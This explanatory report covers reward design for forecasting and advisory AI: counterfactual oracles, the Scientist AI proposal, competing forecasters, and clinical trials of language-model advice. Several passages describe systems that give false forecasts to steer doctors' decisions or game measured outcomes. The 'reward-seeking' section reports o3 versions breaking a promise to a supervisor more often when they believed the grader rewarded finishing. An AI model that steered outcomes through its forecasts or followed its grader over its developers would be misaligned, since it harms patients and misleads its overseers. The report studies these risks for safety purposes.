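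Boeken and colleagues propose basing the reward only on the first part of the squared error, the squared gap between the forecast and the risk it produces. Developers can't observe that risk directly, but they can estimate it from groups of similar cases. If 100 similar pupils each receive a forecast of 0% and 10 drop out, the squared gap is 0.01. Subtracting 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 99, or about 0.0009, corrects for chance variation in the number who drop out. A forecast of 50% would produce a risk of 50%, so the corrected gap would average zero, the best possible result.

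This removes the reward for making outcomes predictable, and it works even if nobody knows how people respond to the forecast. But it needs several cases with the same forecast and action, which may be hard to find for an unusual patient. It also gives no reason to prefer 10% to 90% in the bank example, since both forecasts come true.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody sees

Another approach is to make the reward independent of the answer's effect. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, where an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Each time the system answers, there is a small chance that an automatic process hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the system for accuracy. If people see the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens next.

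A system trained this way gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it is rewarded only for answers that no one reads. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which the actual outcome no longer affects the reward. The hidden answers resemble a hold-out set, but they are used to calculate the reward as well as to provide clean data.

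In the school example, the system would forecast 30%, and publishing that forecast would raise the actual risk to 34%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 and was predicted to make 6 therefore made 7.8. With training, the error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for those that people saw.

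Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer predicting what would happen if nobody read it describes the wrong world, since anyone reading it knows that somebody has. This objection is strong for an investor who wants to know what a share will be worth after the forecast comes out, but it matters much less for a warning. A doctor deciding whether to respond to a sepsis alert needs to know what is likely to happen without the alert, and hopes to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

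The practical difficulties are greater. The reward depends on keeping some answers hidden until the outcome is known, so the ethical objections to withholding a sepsis score apply here too. A question about whether a treatment will work gets a useful answer only if somebody gives the treatment in the hidden cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict what happens when people read the second one's answer. A doctor who gets no answer from one chatbot could easily ask another.

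One approach is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this as significant progress but not a complete solution. If other AI predictors exist in that hypothetical world, each may be trying to predict the others, so predictions could still depend on other predictions.

### Forecasts for each action

A system can also give the risk under each action, as described in the earlier section on prediction under interventions. This can allow a correct forecast when no single forecast would be correct. Boeken and colleagues imagine policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In their example, many cases always occur without distancing and never occur with it. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the cases it predicts, while a lower forecast leaves them to occur.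 The system can still be correct if it forecasts many cases without distancing and few with it.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. A patient who hears a bad prognosis and stops eating has been affected in another way, and the forecasts would have to allow for that too.

Rewarding these forecasts for accuracy can favor a false forecast that leads people to choose the worse action. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier research, a good outcome has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. Suppose these are treatments, and doctors choose the one with the better forecast. If the system reports the true chances, doctors choose A, and the average squared error is 0.25. If it reports 20% for A and 25% for B, they choose B, and the error falls to 0.19, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one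 with a 50% chance.

For every 100 patients, 25 fewer recover, yet an audit would find nothing wrong, because the forecast for B is correct and the false forecast for A is never tested, since nobody receives A. The error in the invented ECMO score went uncorrected for the same reason, even though the score was not rewarded for steering decisions.

Randomly assigning some patients to each treatment would expose the false forecast, if doctors consider both treatments acceptable. If they don't, Hudson proposes using two forecasting systems and rewarding each for how much more accurate it is than the other on the treatment given. Doctors use the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one system forecasts a 20% risk for A and the other gives an honest 50%, they choose A. The first system's expected error is 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so the false forecast earns less. Making the outcome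 easier to predict would give neither system an advantage.

Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, only this kind of competition can make honest forecasting the best strategy without building the decision-maker's preferences into the reward. One condition is that both systems have the true probabilities. In practice, they would have different information and make mistakes. Hudson has tested the method only in a toy simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training for accuracy made the simulated system better at predicting the results of chosen actions but worse at predicting the results of all actions, and the simulated user's benefit stopped rising. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved and the benefit kept rising.

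### Should good outcomes earn the reward?

Advice is usually meant to help people, but rewarding a system when they do well can encourage false forecasts. In the school example, this reward would favour a forecast of 0%, which is false because 10 pupils in 100 then drop out, but which leads to a far better result for the pupils than the honest forecast of 50%. A system that warned of sepsis could similarly earn more by exaggerating the risk, if doctors would otherwise respond too slowly.

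An advisory AI rewarded for the outcomes of people's decisions is a planner that acts through those decisions. Its developers must specify what counts as a good outcome, and the system may find ways to improve the measured result without improving the outcome itself. For example, a system rewarded for reducing recorded cases of a disease could earn that reward by advising against testing.

Rewarding outcomes also encourages honesty in the special case where the system gives a forecast for each treatment, doctors always choose the treatment with the best forecast, and the reward matches their goal. An honest system then earns the maximum reward because it leads doctors to the best treatment. But a system that forecasts 90% for treatment A instead of 50% earns the same reward if doctors would choose A either way. Boeken and colleagues show that a small bonus for accuracy can rule out such false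 forecasts for the chosen treatment. The bonus must be too small to reward steering doctors to a worse treatment, so the developers need to know the smallest difference between treatments in advance.

Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, separate prediction from the choice of goal. They distinguish *forecasting*, which aims for accuracy, from *steering*, which aims for a preferred outcome. A single predictor estimates the chance of the outcome for each kind of person under each possible decision. Users can then set their own goal and calculate which decision serves it best, without training a new model. One school might use the predictor to reduce dropout, and another to balance dropout against the cost of extra lessons.

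They prove that such a predictor can exist without being a perfect model of the world. For each goal in a stated set, it need only lead to decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a stated set of decision rules. Their training method requires data in which decisions about people were made at random, and it assumes that decisions affect people's outcomes but not their features.

For medical advice, this seems the most promising of the objectives in the table, because people still choose the goal and can be asked to defend it. But hospitals can't randomly assign most serious decisions, and without randomized data the predictor depends on the same untestable assumptions about confounding as any other prediction under interventions. It also doesn't prevent manipulation, since a user who wants low dropout by any means could use it to find the most effective false forecast.

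### The "Scientist AI" proposal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build a powerful predictor that has no stake in what happens. Their first full account, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggested asking it to forecast what would happen if its answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. A second copy of the system would then judge whether showing the answer to people could cause harm.

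In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor only to explain a fixed set of data. The data would keep facts separate from claims, so a sentence in an article would count as evidence that somebody wrote it, not that it is true. No version of the predictor would earn a reward, or be chosen over another version, because of what happened after people read its answers.

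The predictor could still estimate the effect of an answer. In the school example, it might estimate that publishing 0% leads to a risk of 10%, while publishing 50% leads to a risk of 50%. Separate software would then decide what to publish, following written criteria that people can audit. It would look for an answer that stays true once published, and if there were several, it might choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. If there were none, it would choose one that comes close to staying true.

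The software could also withhold the answer if publishing it seemed to add too much danger compared with saying nothing. In the school example, publishing the honest forecast raises dropout from 30 in 100 to 50 in 100, but software designed only to find true forecasts would still publish it.

Heitzig is concerned about the choice between several true answers. In his example, an oracle forecasts whether a start-up will succeed, and investors read the forecast. Either 10% or 90% would come true if announced, so whoever picks the number sets the company's chance of success. He proposes a mathematical rule that reports a range instead. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the risk with no information to the level where repeated forecasts would settle, which is 30% to 50% in the school example.

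People still have to decide which version of the rule produces the range. For the start-up, one version gives values between 10% and 40%, and another gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. In Heitzig's approach, people choose the version in advance so that the system has no choice to make. The method also requires estimates of how people would react to ranges that nobody has ever announced.

Bengio and colleagues support their design with a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. That chance is at most the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training errors, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If one in a million were dangerous and training could raise this tenfold, the chance would be at most one in 100,000. They argue that the share is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors,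 and that the factor is small because training never rewards the effects of answers.

These arguments concern a design and are not based on measurements of a working system. The paper sets requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished method for doing it. Its guarantee also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. Such a mistake would have endangered the asthma patients in the pneumonia records, even though the model had no stake in the outcome.

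### Do trained systems pursue what is scored?

The arguments about rewards assume that a trained system will find the highest-scoring answers, which it may not. It might learn habits that usually score well, such as reporting what the evidence suggests, and keep following them even when a different answer would score higher. Hudson's simulation shows that a system can learn to steer the user's choice, but its training calculation explicitly included the forecast's effect on that choice.

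*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests large language models for a more general property, *reward-seeking*, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that acts to get a high grade and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

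Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing the models' beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that used rewards to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version further, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

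| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Another 14 coding tests covered other preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Across these tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preference over that of users or developers also rose on average during training, though the trend varied between tests. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

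This is good evidence that training with rewards can make a model more responsive to what it believes is rewarded. It doesn't show that any model has distorted a forecast to change an outcome, since none of these tests involved people acting on predictions. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a public product normally receives. Still, the result makes one of Hudson's routes more plausible, in which a reward-seeking adviser that believes its forecasts will be graded against real outcomes might steer those outcomes, even if its developers trained it only on historical data.

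### What trials of language-model advice measure

Language models have far more ways to influence people than risk scores do. A score is one number about one outcome, while a chatbot also decides which risks to mention, what to recommend and how confident to sound. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* warns that an oracle with this much freedom could phrase an answer so that giving it makes it true. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest limiting some systems to a list of answers that people have judged safe, which would make them more like risk scores. This limits what a system can do with one answer, but an answer from the list can still be self-fulfilling.

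Advice in ordinary language often can't be checked against a single outcome. Developers commonly reward language models for answers that human raters prefer, which Bengio and colleagues describe as rewarding answers for their effect on the rater. This training creates an incentive to give convincing advice, regardless of what later happens to the patient.

Trials with doctors have mostly measured the quality of decisions. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Those with it scored 6.5 percentage points higher on a marking scheme written by experts and took about two minutes longer per case. The trial involved no patients, so it couldn't measure whether the better answers would improve patients' health.

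*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians in Nairobi, Kenya, who did or did not have a tool that checked their decisions and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. A slightly smaller share of these clinicians' patients later said they were not feeling better, but the difference could have been due to chance. The tool may also have led clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make their care look better to a reviewer than it was.

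*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) measured how a language model's errors influence doctors. The study gave a model's advice to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI. Half of them received some advice with deliberate errors, and their diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower than the other half's. If a model earned a higher reward for a false answer, that answer could therefore change what doctors do.

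These studies tested finished systems, which is safer than training them on outcomes. A developer who releases only the versions that do well in trials is still selecting for their effects on people, but choosing between a few versions is much less likely to produce manipulative advice than adjusting a system after each of millions of graded answers. A trial works as a check only if it measures something the system can't improve just by being persuasive, such as deaths or hospital admissions, rather than the opinion of someone who has read the advice.
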